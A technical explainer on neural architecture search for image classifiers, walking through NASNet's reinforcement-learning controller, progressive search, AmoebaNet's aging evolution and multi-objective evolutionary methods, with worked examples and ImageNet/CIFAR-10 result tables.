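# Neural architecture search for image classifiers: how it works, what it costs and how robust its networks are

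## Image classifiers and the parts of an architecture search

Neural architecture search (NAS) is a family of methods in which an algorithm, rather than a person, chooses the layout of a neural network. The algorithm proposes candidate layouts, scores them, and uses the scores to decide what to propose next. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers, many of them at Google, used NAS to produce widely used image classifiers, including NASNet, AmoebaNet, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet.

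### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier takes a grid of pixels, each described by three numbers for red, green and blue, and returns a score for every category on a fixed list. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The classifier picks the category with the largest number, and that number is its confidence score.

Layers of arithmetic turn the input image into the network's outputs, using adjustable numbers called weights. A large classifier has tens of millions of weights or more. Training starts from random weights. It runs labelled images through the network, uses a loss function to measure how far the outputs are from the correct labels, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

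A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs, their number and width, and which ones feed into which. Training does not change it. More layers and wider layers let a network fit more complicated patterns, but they also let it overfit, which means memorising accidental details of the training images and then doing worse on new ones. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) illustrates overfitting with a small network that grows until it draws small, isolated regions around single training points.

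Most of the layers in these networks are convolutions. A convolution slides a small window, commonly 3 pixels by 3, across its input. At each position it multiplies the values in the window by a set of weights (a filter) and adds up the products, and the sums form a new grid, or channel. A layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, and each one takes every channel of the previous layer as input. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so if it detects a certain kind of edge, it can do so anywhere in the input.

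A 3×3 convolution with C input channels and C output channels has 9C² weights. A separable convolution first applies one 3×3 filter to each channel, which takes 9C weights, and then mixes the channels with a 1×1 convolution, which takes C². At C = 128, the separable convolution has 17,536 weights, compared with 147,456 for the ordinary one. *MobileNets* (2017), which uses this operation in a family of networks for phones, reports that it cuts computation by a factor of 8 to 9 with a small loss of accuracy.

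Pooling has no weights. It replaces each small patch with its largest value (max pooling) or its mean (average pooling). Hand-designed networks usually pool in steps of two pixels, which halves the grid's height and width.

A skip connection passes a layer's input unchanged around one or more layers. In the most common form, the network adds this input to the output of those layers, giving y = F(x) + x. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, used skip connections to make deeper networks more accurate. Without them, a 34-layer network made more errors on the ImageNet photographs than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). It also did worse on its own training images, so overfitting could not be the reason. With skip connections, the error rate was 25.0% for 34 layers and 27.9% for 18. The researchers hypothesised that when a layer can't usefully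 change its input, learning to push F towards zero is easier than learning to copy the input through a stack of convolutions.

Four families of hand-designed networks serve as the main points of comparison for searched ones:

- VGG. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, stacked 3×3 convolutions and max pooling in a straight line, up to 19 layers deep.
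- ResNet. These are the networks with skip connections from He and colleagues, up to 152 layers deep on ImageNet.
- DenseNet. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, fed each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, and set them side by side (concatenation) where a ResNet adds them.
- WideResNet. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, made ResNets shallower and gave each layer more channels. The label WRN-28-10 means 28 convolutional layers with ten times the original width.

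### Datasets, accuracy and the three kinds of data

Most NAS papers use two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. It is small enough for a researcher to train thousands of networks on it. ImageNet has over 14 million hand-labelled photographs in more than 20,000 categories, but published results are almost always for a 1,000-category subset with about 1.28 million training images. That subset comes from the annual contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*.

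Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's first answer is correct. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the true label is among the five highest scores. Inception V3, a hand-designed Google network, reaches 78.8% top-1 accuracy and 94.4% top-5 accuracy. The contest ranked entries by top-5 error, and the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Hand-designed networks had therefore already beaten the human score on this test when NASNet appeared, and searched networks were competing for the last percentage point or two.

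A network learns its weights from training images. Validation images, which it does not train on, are used to compare designs, and test images are used only for the final accuracy figure. Keeping these sets separate is especially important in NAS because a search compares so many designs. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), who introduced NASNet in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, held back 5,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images for validation and scored 20,000 candidates on them. On 5,000 images, a network whose true accuracy is 95% will typically score about 0.3 percentage points too high or too low by chance. The best of 20,000 scores almost certainly includes some good luck, so an unbiased accuracy figure requires images that played no part in the choice.

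This rule is easy to follow on CIFAR-10, and Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) state in *DARTS* that they never used the test set for search or selection. It is harder to follow on ImageNet because the organisers keep the labels of its 100,000 test images private, so researchers often report accuracy on the 50,000 public validation images instead. Simonyan and Zisserman did so in most of their experiments. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), who produced AmoebaNet in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, did the same, but set aside a separate 50,000 examples for validation. An "ImageNet accuracy" in this literature is therefore often measured on images that the field has used for years.

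### The three parts of a search

Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divide NAS methods along three lines.

The search space is the set of architectures that the search may consider. People define it, usually based on what has worked before. This makes the problem smaller but also introduces human bias, because the search cannot find a kind of layout that its designers left out.

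The search strategy determines which architecture to try next. It can simply draw candidates at random. Reinforcement learning trains a second network, the controller, to propose architectures. Evolutionary methods make small changes to candidates that have scored well. Gradient methods combine the options in a mixture and adjust the mixing weights.

The remaining part of a search is scoring the candidates. The most direct way to score an architecture is to train it in full and measure it on validation data, but doing this for every candidate takes a great deal of computation. Most searches instead use a proxy task, with a smaller network, a smaller dataset or a shorter training run. In the NASNet search, each candidate was a small network trained on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs (passes through the training images). Real and colleagues trained candidates for 25 epochs during their search and the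 enlarged CIFAR-10 networks for 600 epochs at the end. Another shortcut is to let all candidates share the weights of one large network, called a supernet.

A proxy score can be far too low and still be useful, as long as it ranks the candidates correctly. But Elsken and colleagues point to results in which the ranking changed dramatically when the proxy differed too much from full training.

### The objective as a two-level problem

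The aim of a search has a compact mathematical form, which Liu, Simonyan and Yang write out. Let A stand for the architecture and w for the weights, let T(w, A) be the loss on the training data and V(w, A) the loss on the validation data. Then the task is:

choose A to minimise V(w(A), A), where w(A) is the w that minimises T(w, A).

The inner level is ordinary training, and the outer level compares architectures using their trained weights. Shukla and colleagues compare this to a manufacturer who sets a wholesale price knowing that the retailer will respond by placing the order that suits it best.

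*DARTS* gives a toy example with one number, A, for the architecture and one, w, for the weights. The training loss is T = w² − 2Aw + A², or (w − A)², and the validation loss is V = Aw − 2A + 1. Training minimizes T by setting w equal to A. Substituting this into V gives A² − 2A + 1, or (A − 1)², so the best architecture is A = 1, with w = 1. Without the inner level, both numbers could be chosen freely and V would have no minimum. The inner problem takes one line of algebra in this example, but a real classifier needs another training run for every new A, which is why the search takes so much computation.

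Using two different losses guards against overfitting. If the outer level also used training loss, the search would favour the architectures that memorise best. In practice, the reinforcement-learning and evolutionary searches replace V with validation accuracy, and they use the weights from a short proxy run because they never reach the true w(A).

### The NASNet search space

Zoph and colleagues noticed that successful hand-designed networks repeat a motif many times, and they searched only for the motif. Their search space fixes the network's overall structure in advance as a stack of cells. A normal cell keeps the height and width of its input, while a reduction cell halves both, and the number of filters then doubles. For CIFAR-10, the stack has three runs of N normal cells, with a reduction cell between consecutive runs. ImageNet networks have extra reduction steps near the input because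 the images are larger. Within a network, the normal cells share one architecture and the reduction cells share another, but each cell has its own weights.

The search fills in the two cells. Real and colleagues give the construction exactly:

1. A cell begins with two hidden states (intermediate grids of values), namely the outputs of the two cells before it. The very first cell takes two copies of the input image.
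2. A pairwise combination picks two hidden states, applies one operation to each, and adds the results. It may pick the same state or the same operation twice. The sum is a new hidden state, and later combinations can use it.
3. There are exactly five such combinations.
4. Any hidden states that no combination has used get concatenated, and the result is the output of the cell.

Researchers set the size of the network by hand, by choosing N, the number of normal cells in each run, and F, the number of filters in the first run. This lets them use a proxy task. They can run the search with small N and F on CIFAR-10, then stack more and wider copies of the best cells and train the resulting network from scratch on ImageNet.

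The AmoebaNet version of the space has eight operations: the identity, which passes its input through unchanged and so lets the search create skip connections; 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 separable convolutions; 3×3 average pooling; 3×3 max pooling; a 3×3 dilated separable convolution, whose window has gaps and so covers a wider area; and a 1×7 convolution followed by a 7×1. Zoph and colleagues originally chose 13 operations that were common in the literature. Liu, Zoph and colleagues cut the list to these eight in *Progressive Neural Architecture Search* (2017) because the earlier search had never used the others.

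They also counted the possibilities. The first combination picks twice from two hidden states and twice from eight operations, which gives 2² × 8² = 256 options. The second has three states to pick from, the third four, and so on up to six. Multiplied out, one cell has

(2·3·4·5·6)² × 8¹⁰ ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁴

possible wirings. A network needs a normal and a reduction cell, and the pair has about 3 × 10²⁹.

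Many of these are duplicates. Swapping the two halves of a combination changes nothing, so only 136 of the 256 options for a one-combination cell are distinct. The *Progressive* paper gives around 10¹² distinct five-combination cells. Published sizes for "the NASNet space" differ for reasons like this. *Evolving Search Space for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) lists 7.1 × 10¹⁶, the result of the same calculation for one cell with 13 operations. Liu, Zoph and colleagues give 10²⁸ for the original space, but a straight count of cell pairs with 13 operations is about 5 × 10³³, so they must have counted differently. By any of these figures, a search that trains 20,000 candidates covers almost none of the space.

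### What the score leaves out

The objective contains only validation loss or validation accuracy, so it does not constrain any other property of the network. Real and colleagues found a harmless example of this when they searched the same space with evolution and with reinforcement learning, using 20,000 candidates per run and scoring them on accuracy alone. The final networks were about equally accurate, but those from reinforcement learning needed more computation per image, which was not part of the score.

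The safety question is whether the same happens to properties that matter more. A classifier may mislabel an image that someone has altered slightly to fool it. It may also lose accuracy on blurred or unfamiliar photographs, assign higher confidence to its predictions than its accuracy justifies, or make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. Selecting for accuracy could reduce any of these problems, if they happen to lessen as accuracy rises, or make them worse, and the only way to find out is to measure them.

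## Search by reinforcement learning: from the first controller to NASNet

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for each result, and makes the better-scoring actions more likely. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used it to design image classifiers. Reinforcement learning can do this because it needs only the score. Ordinary training would need a gradient of accuracy with respect to the architecture, which doesn't exist because a filter can't change gradually from 3×3 to 5×5.

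### The first controller

The controller is a recurrent network, which produces a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory of the earlier items. The one in the 2016 search had two layers of 35 units. A round of the search goes like this:

1. The controller computes a softmax over the possible filter heights for the first layer (1, 3, 5 or 7) and samples one. That choice becomes an input to the next step, where it samples the filter width, and then the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64). It repeats this for every layer.
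2. At each layer, it also computes a probability of a link from every earlier layer and samples which links to include. This is how skip connections get into the design.
3. A separate program builds the network, trains it for 50 epochs on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and measures its accuracy on another 5,000.
4. The reward is the highest validation accuracy of the last five epochs, cubed. Cubing stretches differences near the top, so that a gap between 92% and 94% grows from 0.020 to 0.052.
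5. The reward changes the controller's weights, and the next round begins.

Random wiring often gives a network that can't run, so a few fixed rules repair it. For example, a layer with no input receives the image, and outputs that no layer uses go to the final classifier.

A 15-layer network has 64 possible filter settings per layer and 105 possible links between layers, which gives about 5 × 10⁵⁸ architectures. The search trained 12,800 networks, starting with 6 layers and adding two more after every 1,600 candidates.

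### The REINFORCE gradient and its baseline

Let θ stand for the controller's weights, a₁ to a_T for its choices, and R for the reward. The aim is to maximise J(θ), the average reward of the architectures that the controller samples. Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a rule from 1992, which estimates the gradient of J from a batch of m architectures:

∇J ≈ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) · (Rₖ − b)

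The term ∇ log P is the direction in which the weights must move to make a choice more probable. The bracket sets how far they move, and a negative bracket reverses the direction. The baseline b is here a moving average of the accuracies of earlier architectures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that subtracting the baseline measures how good the outcome was compared with what was expected, instead of how good it was on its own.

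Take a controller with a single decision, between operations A and B. It holds a score for each, z_A and z_B, both 0, so the softmax gives each operation a probability of 50%. It samples A, the network earns a reward of 0.94, and the baseline is 0.92. (The toy uses plain accuracy, without the cube.)

- The derivative of log P(A) is 1 − P(A) = 0.5 with respect to z_A, and −P(B) = −0.5 with respect to z_B.
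- Multiplying by 0.94 − 0.92 = 0.02 gives +0.01 and −0.01.
- With a step size of 1, the new scores are 0.01 and −0.01, so P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.02)) ≈ 0.505.

One slightly better than average result has moved A from 50% to 50.5%.

Without the baseline, the same sample would multiply the derivatives by 0.94 and push A to about 72%. Sampling B first would have pushed B to 71%, even if B were worse and always earned 0.90. With these rewards, the update to z_A is +0.47 when the controller samples A and −0.45 when it samples B. The average is the correct value, 0.01, but each update is off by 0.46, so it takes about 2,000 samples to reduce the error in the average to about 0.01. With a baseline of 0.92, the update is +0.01 whichever operation the controller samples.

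The baseline leaves the average update unchanged because the probabilities always add up to 1. Weighted by P, the terms ∇ log P therefore sum to the gradient of 1, which is zero, and they still sum to zero when multiplied by any b that doesn't depend on the current choice. In a real search, unlike the toy example, the moving average lags behind the controller and training is noisy. A baseline usually reduces the variance, but *ABC* (Pan, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) gives a counterexample in which even the exact expected reward fails to do so.

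A baseline also doesn't identify which choices improved the reward. Every filter size and link in an architecture gets the same Rₖ − b, so a poor choice in an excellent network becomes more probable along with the good ones. Only comparing many architectures separates the good choices from the poor ones, which is one reason the method needs thousands of trained networks.

### What the first search found on CIFAR-10

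Zoph and Le took the architecture with the best validation accuracy, tuned its training settings with a small grid search, and measured its accuracy once on the test images. They ran three versions of the architecture search.

In the simplest version, the filters moved one pixel at a time and there was no pooling. The search produced a 15-layer network with a test error of 5.50%. Removing all of its skip connections raised the error to 7.97%, while connecting every layer to every other gave 5.56%. In the second version, the controller could also choose larger steps for the filters. This larger search space contains every network in the smaller one, but the error rose to 6.01%, so the controller hadn't found the best network available.

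Zoph and Le designed more of the third version by hand. They placed pooling layers at positions 13 and 24, and made each of the controller's 13 layer choices stand for a densely linked block of three layers. The resulting 39-layer network had an error of 4.47%. They then added 40 filters to every layer, which lowered the error to 3.65% and raised the size to 37.4 million weights.

The best hand-designed networks were then DenseNets. Zoph and Le mainly compared their network with a DenseNet that had 3.74% error, and the difference was nine of the 10,000 test images, well within chance. A newer version, DenseNet-BC, had already reached 3.46% with 25.6 million weights. Zoph and Le didn't consider that an exact comparison, because DenseNet-BC saves weights by using 1×1 convolutions and their network did not. The first search had still roughly matched the best human designs on a small dataset,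 though 0.82 points of its final result came from people making the network wider.

### NASNet: search a cell, then stack it

The 2016 controller designed a whole network for 32×32 images, and running the same search on ImageNet would have taken far too much computation. Zoph and colleagues therefore had the controller design only the normal cell and the reduction cell. This takes 50 choices, five for each combination, including whether to add or concatenate the two results. Liu and colleagues reported that the controller never came to favor concatenation, and they dropped that option from their own *Progressive* search.

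The learning rule also changed, from REINFORCE to proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO still compares each reward with a baseline, but it clips the objective, which discourages large changes to a probability from a single batch. Zoph and colleagues found it faster and more stable than REINFORCE. *Improving the sample-efficiency of neural architecture search with reinforcement learning* (2021) compared the two rules in a search with shared weights on CIFAR-10. PPO reached slightly higher validation accuracy with fewer samples.

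After the search had tried 20,000 candidates, Zoph and colleagues trained the top 250 to convergence on CIFAR-10 and kept the best, NASNet-A. They then enlarged it for ImageNet, reusing only its wiring and not its trained weights.

On CIFAR-10, a large NASNet-A had an error of 2.40%, averaged over five runs, against 2.56% for the best hand-designed network, Shake-Shake. Both networks were trained with cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image. Without cutout, Shake-Shake had the lower error, at 2.86% against 2.97% for NASNet-A.

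The ImageNet results drew more attention:

| Network | Architecture | Weights | Multiply-adds per image | Top-1 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | hand-designed | 55.8M | 13.2B | 80.1% |
| NASNet-A, medium | searched | 22.6M | 4.9B | 80.8% |
| Dual-Path-Net-131 | hand-designed | 79.5M | 32.0B | 81.5% |
| SENet | hand-designed | 145.8M | 42.3B | 82.7% |
| NASNet-A, largest | searched | 88.9M | 23.8B | 82.7% |

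Zoph and colleagues describe NASNet-A as 1.2 points more accurate than the best human-invented architecture, by which they mean Dual-Path-Net-131, the best formally published at the time. But their comparison also includes SENet, then unpublished, with the same 82.7% accuracy as NASNet-A. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) confirms SENet's figure, reporting a top-1 error of 17.28%. NASNet-A therefore only tied with the best hand-designed network on accuracy, but it needed 44% less computation per image. Its advantage was larger at small sizes, where a version for phones reached 74.0%, compared with 70.6% for MobileNet at nearly the same computation.

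These 2017 records did not last long. The following year, Real and colleagues reported 83.9% for a much larger evolved network, and they note that other researchers then reached 84.3%.

The general method is still in use. *Transformer-Guided Swarm Intelligence for Frugal Neural Architecture Search* (2026) keeps REINFORCE and the moving-average baseline but replaces the recurrent controller with a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), the controller is a language model trained with PPO. It reads the current training script and a log of recent experiments and proposes an edit to the code, so the search is no longer limited to a fixed set of operations.

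### Progressive NAS: a similar result without a controller

Liu and colleagues reached slightly higher accuracy in nearly the same search space without reinforcement learning. They first trained all 136 distinct cells with a single combination, the simplest kind, and used the scores to fit a small predictor that estimates a cell's accuracy from its description. They then extended each cell by one combination in every possible way, used the predictor to rank the new cells, trained only the 256 most promising, and updated the predictor with their scores. They repeated this until the cells had five combinations, training 136 + 4 × 256 = 1,160 networks in total.

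The progressive search produced PNASNet-5, which has 86.1 million weights and reached 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, the reinforcement-learning search needed 5,808 networks to find a cell as good as the one the progressive search found with 1,160. This fivefold advantage fell to about twofold with another type of predictor.

After training on smaller cells, the predictor ranked five-combination cells only roughly. Its rank correlation with their true scores was 0.47 (1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relation). If a predictor this rough can replace the controller, a strong result from this search space is weak evidence for reinforcement learning in particular.

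### Noise, settings and transfer

Training the same architecture twice gives two different accuracies, but the controller doesn't account for this noise in its reward. *NATS-Bench* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trained all 15,625 of its cells, several of them repeatedly, and compared a ranking based on one random run per cell with a ranking based on averages. Among the top 20% of cells on CIFAR-10, the Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.77, so they disagree on roughly one pair in nine. The controller therefore reinforces some choices only because a training run was lucky.

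Short training adds to the problem. Liu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the NASNet-A cell ranked 70th among the 250 finalists before the longer training. Zoph and colleagues thus chose the final cell by comparing the finalists after longer training, a step in which the controller had no part. If they had taken the controller's top-scoring candidate, they would have published a different network.

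The controller is also a neural network with its own training settings, including its learning rate, its batch size and how much it explores. Real and colleagues needed a well-tuned controller to compare with evolution, so they started from Zoph and colleagues' tuned settings and tried eight learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.0032. They settled on 0.0008, more than double the original 0.00035. Each such trial requires running a search, so few groups had the computing resources for many of them.

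The assumption I'd call the most important, if this were a bet, is that a good cell for CIFAR-10 is also good for ImageNet.

The reward includes no ImageNet score, so the search never tests whether cells that do well on CIFAR-10 also do well on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues later found a rank correlation of 0.727 between accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs and accuracy on ImageNet. The correlation fell to 0.505 among cells that scored above 89% on CIFAR-10, which are the only ones a search would consider keeping.

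Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, trained 500 randomly sampled architectures on ImageNet and eight other datasets and found a much lower rank correlation, −0.104, between errors on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. The correlation with ImageNet was 0.967 for photographs of insects and −0.436 for photographs of power lines. The number of classes explained part of the mismatch, since the correlation for CIFAR-10 rose to 0.45 against a version of ImageNet cut down to ten classes.

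The two studies varied different things, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Tuggener and colleagues varied the depth and width of the networks and kept the basic block nearly fixed, while Liu and colleagues varied the wiring of the cell. Dong and colleagues tested both kinds of variation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a shrunken ImageNet. The rankings of wirings were broadly consistent across the three datasets, but those of layer widths were quite different. NASNet transfers the wiring, and people set the depth and width again for the new dataset, so it relies on the part that transfers better. Even for wirings, though, the agreement between datasets fell sharply among the top performers, so a search on CIFAR-10 can find a good ImageNet cell but gives little basis for picking the best one.

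## Search by evolution: AmoebaNet and later methods

An evolutionary search, which needs no controller, keeps a population of candidate networks, copies the better ones with small random changes called mutations, and discards others to make room.

### From NEAT to Large-Scale Evolution

Researchers have evolved neural networks since at least 1989, at first by changing only the weights of a fixed architecture. In 2002, Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced NEAT, which evolves the architecture as well. A NEAT mutation changes a weight, adds a connection between two existing nodes, or splits a connection by inserting a node. The algorithm can also merge two parents into one child. It records every node and connection. The networks produced by this line of work were far smaller than modern image classifiers.

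Real, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, mutated whole layers and left the weights to ordinary training. They used eleven mutations, which

- insert or remove a convolution, or insert a layer that passes its input through unchanged;
- add or remove a skip connection;
- change a convolution's filter size, its number of channels, or its stride (how far the filter moves at each step);
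- change the learning rate, reset the weights, or change nothing, which simply gives the network more training.

A mutation could turn a convolution with 10 channels into one with 5 to 20, and depth had no upper limit. All 1,000 networks in the population began with a single layer and no convolutions. 250 workers, each on its own computer, repeatedly picked two networks at random, deleted the less accurate one, copied the other, and mutated and trained the copy. A child kept its parent's weights in every layer whose shape had not changed, so training accumulated over the generations and the final network needed no retraining.

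Five runs on CIFAR-10 gave a mean test accuracy of 94.1%, and the best network reached 94.6%. That was higher than a ResNet (93.4%) but lower than WRN-28-10 (96.0%) and a DenseNet (96.7%). With the same settings, the program reached 77.0% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Without inherited weights, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 92.2%.

As a control, Real and colleagues copied and deleted networks at random, which reached only 87.3% accuracy. The control ran on the same hardware for the same length of time, but it mostly produced small, poor networks, and its running time went into setting them up. It did about 450 times less arithmetic than a typical evolutionary run, so the accuracy gap overstates what selection adds for a given amount of computation.

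The populations also got stuck, at a different accuracy in each run. In a population of two, for example, a network that any single mutation would make worse beats every child it produces, so no child ever replaces it. Larger populations got stuck less badly, but a high-scoring network can stay for the whole run as long as the search deletes only networks that lose a comparison.

### Aging evolution

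In the 2018 paper that introduced AmoebaNet, Real and colleagues changed the rule for deletion. Their algorithm, aging evolution, works like this:

1. Draw P random architectures, with every architecture in the search space equally likely. Train each one, record its validation accuracy, and line the networks up from oldest to newest.
2. Draw S networks from the population at random. The same network can come up more than once.
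3. Copy the architecture of the most accurate network in this sample and mutate the copy.
4. Train the resulting child, record its accuracy, and add it at the new end of the line.
5. Remove the oldest network, whatever its accuracy.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the search has trained its full quota of networks. Return the most accurate one it has ever trained, including those it has removed.

The AmoebaNet search used the NASNet space and two mutations that fit its structure. Each mutation first picks the normal or the reduction cell, then one of that cell's five combinations, then one of the combination's two halves. The hidden state mutation gives that half a different input from within the cell, as long as this creates no loop. The op mutation replaces that half's operation with a random one from the list. In 5% of cycles, the algorithm makes no change and trains the same architecture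 again. The two cells have 20 inputs and 20 operations between them, so a child differs from its parent in at most one of 40 choices.

The sample size S sets how strongly the search favours its best networks. With S = 1, accuracy has no effect on which network becomes the parent, and the method is a type of random search. In the main experiments the population size P was 100 and S was 25, which gives the most accurate network a 22% chance of being the parent in any cycle (1 − 0.99²⁵). A network from the bottom half becomes a parent only if all 25 draws come from that half, which happens about once in 34 million cycles.

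Here is one cycle with P = 5 and S = 3, using invented accuracies:

| | A (oldest) | B | C | D | E (newest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validation accuracy | 92.1% | 93.5% | 91.2% | 90.8% | 92.7% |

- The three draws give A, C and E. E has the highest accuracy of the three, so it is the parent. B is better, but it didn't come up.
- The op mutation picks E's normal cell, second combination, first half, and replaces max pooling with a 3×3 separable convolution.
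- The child, F, trains to 93.0% and joins the line after E.
- A leaves because it is the oldest. The population is now B, C, D, E and F.

The older rule would have removed C, the worst network in the sample. D, the worst in the whole population, survives under either rule. Aging evolution will remove B, the best network in its population, at the end of the next cycle.

### Why remove the oldest network?

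Discarding the best-scoring network can be reasonable because its score may be due to chance. Real and colleagues estimated that the noise in a candidate's measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. With that much noise, the highest score among 100 equally good architectures would typically be about 2.5 points above their true accuracy.

Suppose B's true accuracy is 92% and its 93.5% was luck. Under the older rule, B can leave only as the worst of a sample. While it holds the top score, that takes three draws of B in a row, a chance of 1 in 125. Meanwhile B turns up in 49% of samples and becomes the parent every time, so about half of all new networks would be children of a mediocre architecture. Under aging evolution B has one more cycle in which to reproduce. After that its design survives only through its children, and each child has to train from the beginning,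 with its own luck. A design lasts in the population only if it keeps training well. (Most children carry a mutation, so the retest is usually of a close relative, not of the identical architecture.)

The argument is plausible, but the direct evidence for it comes from a toy problem without neural networks. Each "architecture" is a string of D bits, and its score is the share of zeros plus noise of one percentage point. Correcting one bit raises the true score by 1/D, so beyond D = 100 a single improvement is smaller than the noise. The two rules did about equally well on short strings, but aging did better on longer ones. Unlike real searches, this problem has no difficulty other than noise.

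In small experiments on real networks, aging gave significantly higher accuracy than the older rule in four of five combinations of dataset and search space. The exception was a grayscale version of ImageNet, where the runs were very short. In the two combinations with larger search spaces, every aging run beat every run with the older rule.

Aging doesn't protect the last step, which picks the network with the highest score in the whole history. Real and colleagues therefore took the top 20 networks from each run, enlarged them and trained them for much longer before choosing one.

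The more obvious remedy is to score each candidate several times. *Feedback Over Form* (2026), which used NEAT to evolve pipelines of small language models that write code, recommends three to five runs per candidate. Its scores fell by 5–7% when five-run averages replaced single runs, and the best pipeline after rechecking did not come from the search with the highest score. Repeated scoring is practical when a test takes minutes, but for image classifiers it would multiply the number of training runs. Aging evolution avoids these extra runs because the networks it trains anyway serve as retests.

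### Evolution, reinforcement learning and random search compared

Earlier evolutionary and reinforcement-learning searches had used different search spaces and training code, which made it hard to compare the methods from their results. Real and colleagues compared aging evolution, the NASNet controller and random search on CIFAR-10 with the same search space, code and hardware. They ran each method five times, with 20,000 networks per run. For tuning, they tried five combinations of population size (P) and sample size (S) for evolution and eight learning rates for the controller, and they excluded these tuning runs from the results.

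Evolution was ahead early on, reaching half of its maximum accuracy in roughly half the time that reinforcement learning took. By the 20,000th network, the two had similar accuracy, and both were more accurate than random search. After enlargement, the evolved networks were still more accurate than randomly drawn ones that used about the same computation per image.

The evolved networks also needed less computation than the controller's. Real and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that running hundreds of training jobs in parallel favored small, fast networks, which finish sooner and can start producing children while slower ones are still training.

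The AmoebaNet paper also repeated the comparison between evolution and reinforcement learning at a much smaller scale, using three datasets and search spaces of up to 19 operations and 15 combinations per cell. Evolution did at least as well in all five settings, and at 5,000 networks it was ahead in every one. Its clearest win was in the largest search space. These networks trained for only four epochs, so the comparison measures how quickly each method finds networks that score well after brief training, and the result may not carry over to final accuracy.

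Evolution's practical advantages are therefore mostly speed and simplicity. It has two main settings, no second network to train, and a loop that fits in a few lines of code. Real and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have put reinforcement learning ahead, and that random search might catch up if it ran for long enough. Later critics made the point about random search much more forcefully.

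### AmoebaNet-A

AmoebaNet-A is the evolved architecture with the highest validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. With 3.2 million weights it had a test error of 3.34%, against 3.41% for a NASNet-A of about the same size. On ImageNet, Real and colleagues trained it at two sizes:

| Network | Search method | Weights | Multiply-adds per image | Top-1 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NASNet-A | reinforcement learning | 88.9M | 23.8B | 82.7% |
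| PNASNet-5 | progressive | 86.1M | 25.0B | 82.9% |
| AmoebaNet-A | evolution | 86.7M | 23.1B | 82.8% |
| AmoebaNet-A, enlarged | evolution | 469M | 104B | 83.9% |

An accuracy measured on 50,000 images varies by about 0.17 points by chance alone, so the top three rows are effectively tied. They come from three quite different search methods working in nearly the same search space.

AmoebaNet-A reached its record accuracy of 83.9% after Real and colleagues widened it by hand until they ran out of memory. The enlarged version uses the same two cells but has 5.4 times as many weights and needs 4.5 times as much computation, and its accuracy is 1.1 points higher than the 82.8% of the ordinary-size network. Real and colleagues call AmoebaNet-A the first evolved network to surpass hand-designed ones on ImageNet. They left SENet out of the comparison because its result came from a different version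 of the dataset. SENet scored 82.7%, about the same as AmoebaNet-A at its ordinary size.

People also helped design some of its relatives. For AmoebaNet-D, the researchers identified the mutations that were still helping late in an earlier search and applied more of the same kind by hand. AmoebaNet-D won a Stanford competition for the lowest cost of training to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, at $49.30. The second-best entry, a ResNet, cost noticeably more.

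Cells in the evolved populations fed more hidden states directly into the output than random cells did, by three standard deviations. When the researchers varied this number, accuracy rose with it.

### Evolving for accuracy and computation together

Evolution suits searches with more than one goal because a population can hold many different compromises at once. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A network with 78% accuracy and 450 million multiply-adds dominates one with 77% and 500 million, but not one with 80% and 600 million. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front, and a multi-objective search returns the whole front for the user to choose from.

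Xue, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithm Based on Bi-population with Uniform Sampling*, found that a random starting population is a problem for such searches because it contains almost no very small or very large networks. They drew 5,000 random architectures from a space of phone-sized networks, and the great majority needed between 300 and 400 million multiply-adds. This happens because medium-sized networks can be put together in many more ways than networks at either extreme.

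To address this, the method sorts a large random sample of networks by computation, divides it into equal ranges, and picks some networks from each. One population then evolves from the smallest and largest networks and another from the medium ones, and the first passes its best members to the second. To reduce the number of training runs, a simple statistical model ranks the children, having learned from pairs of scored networks to predict which of two is probably better.

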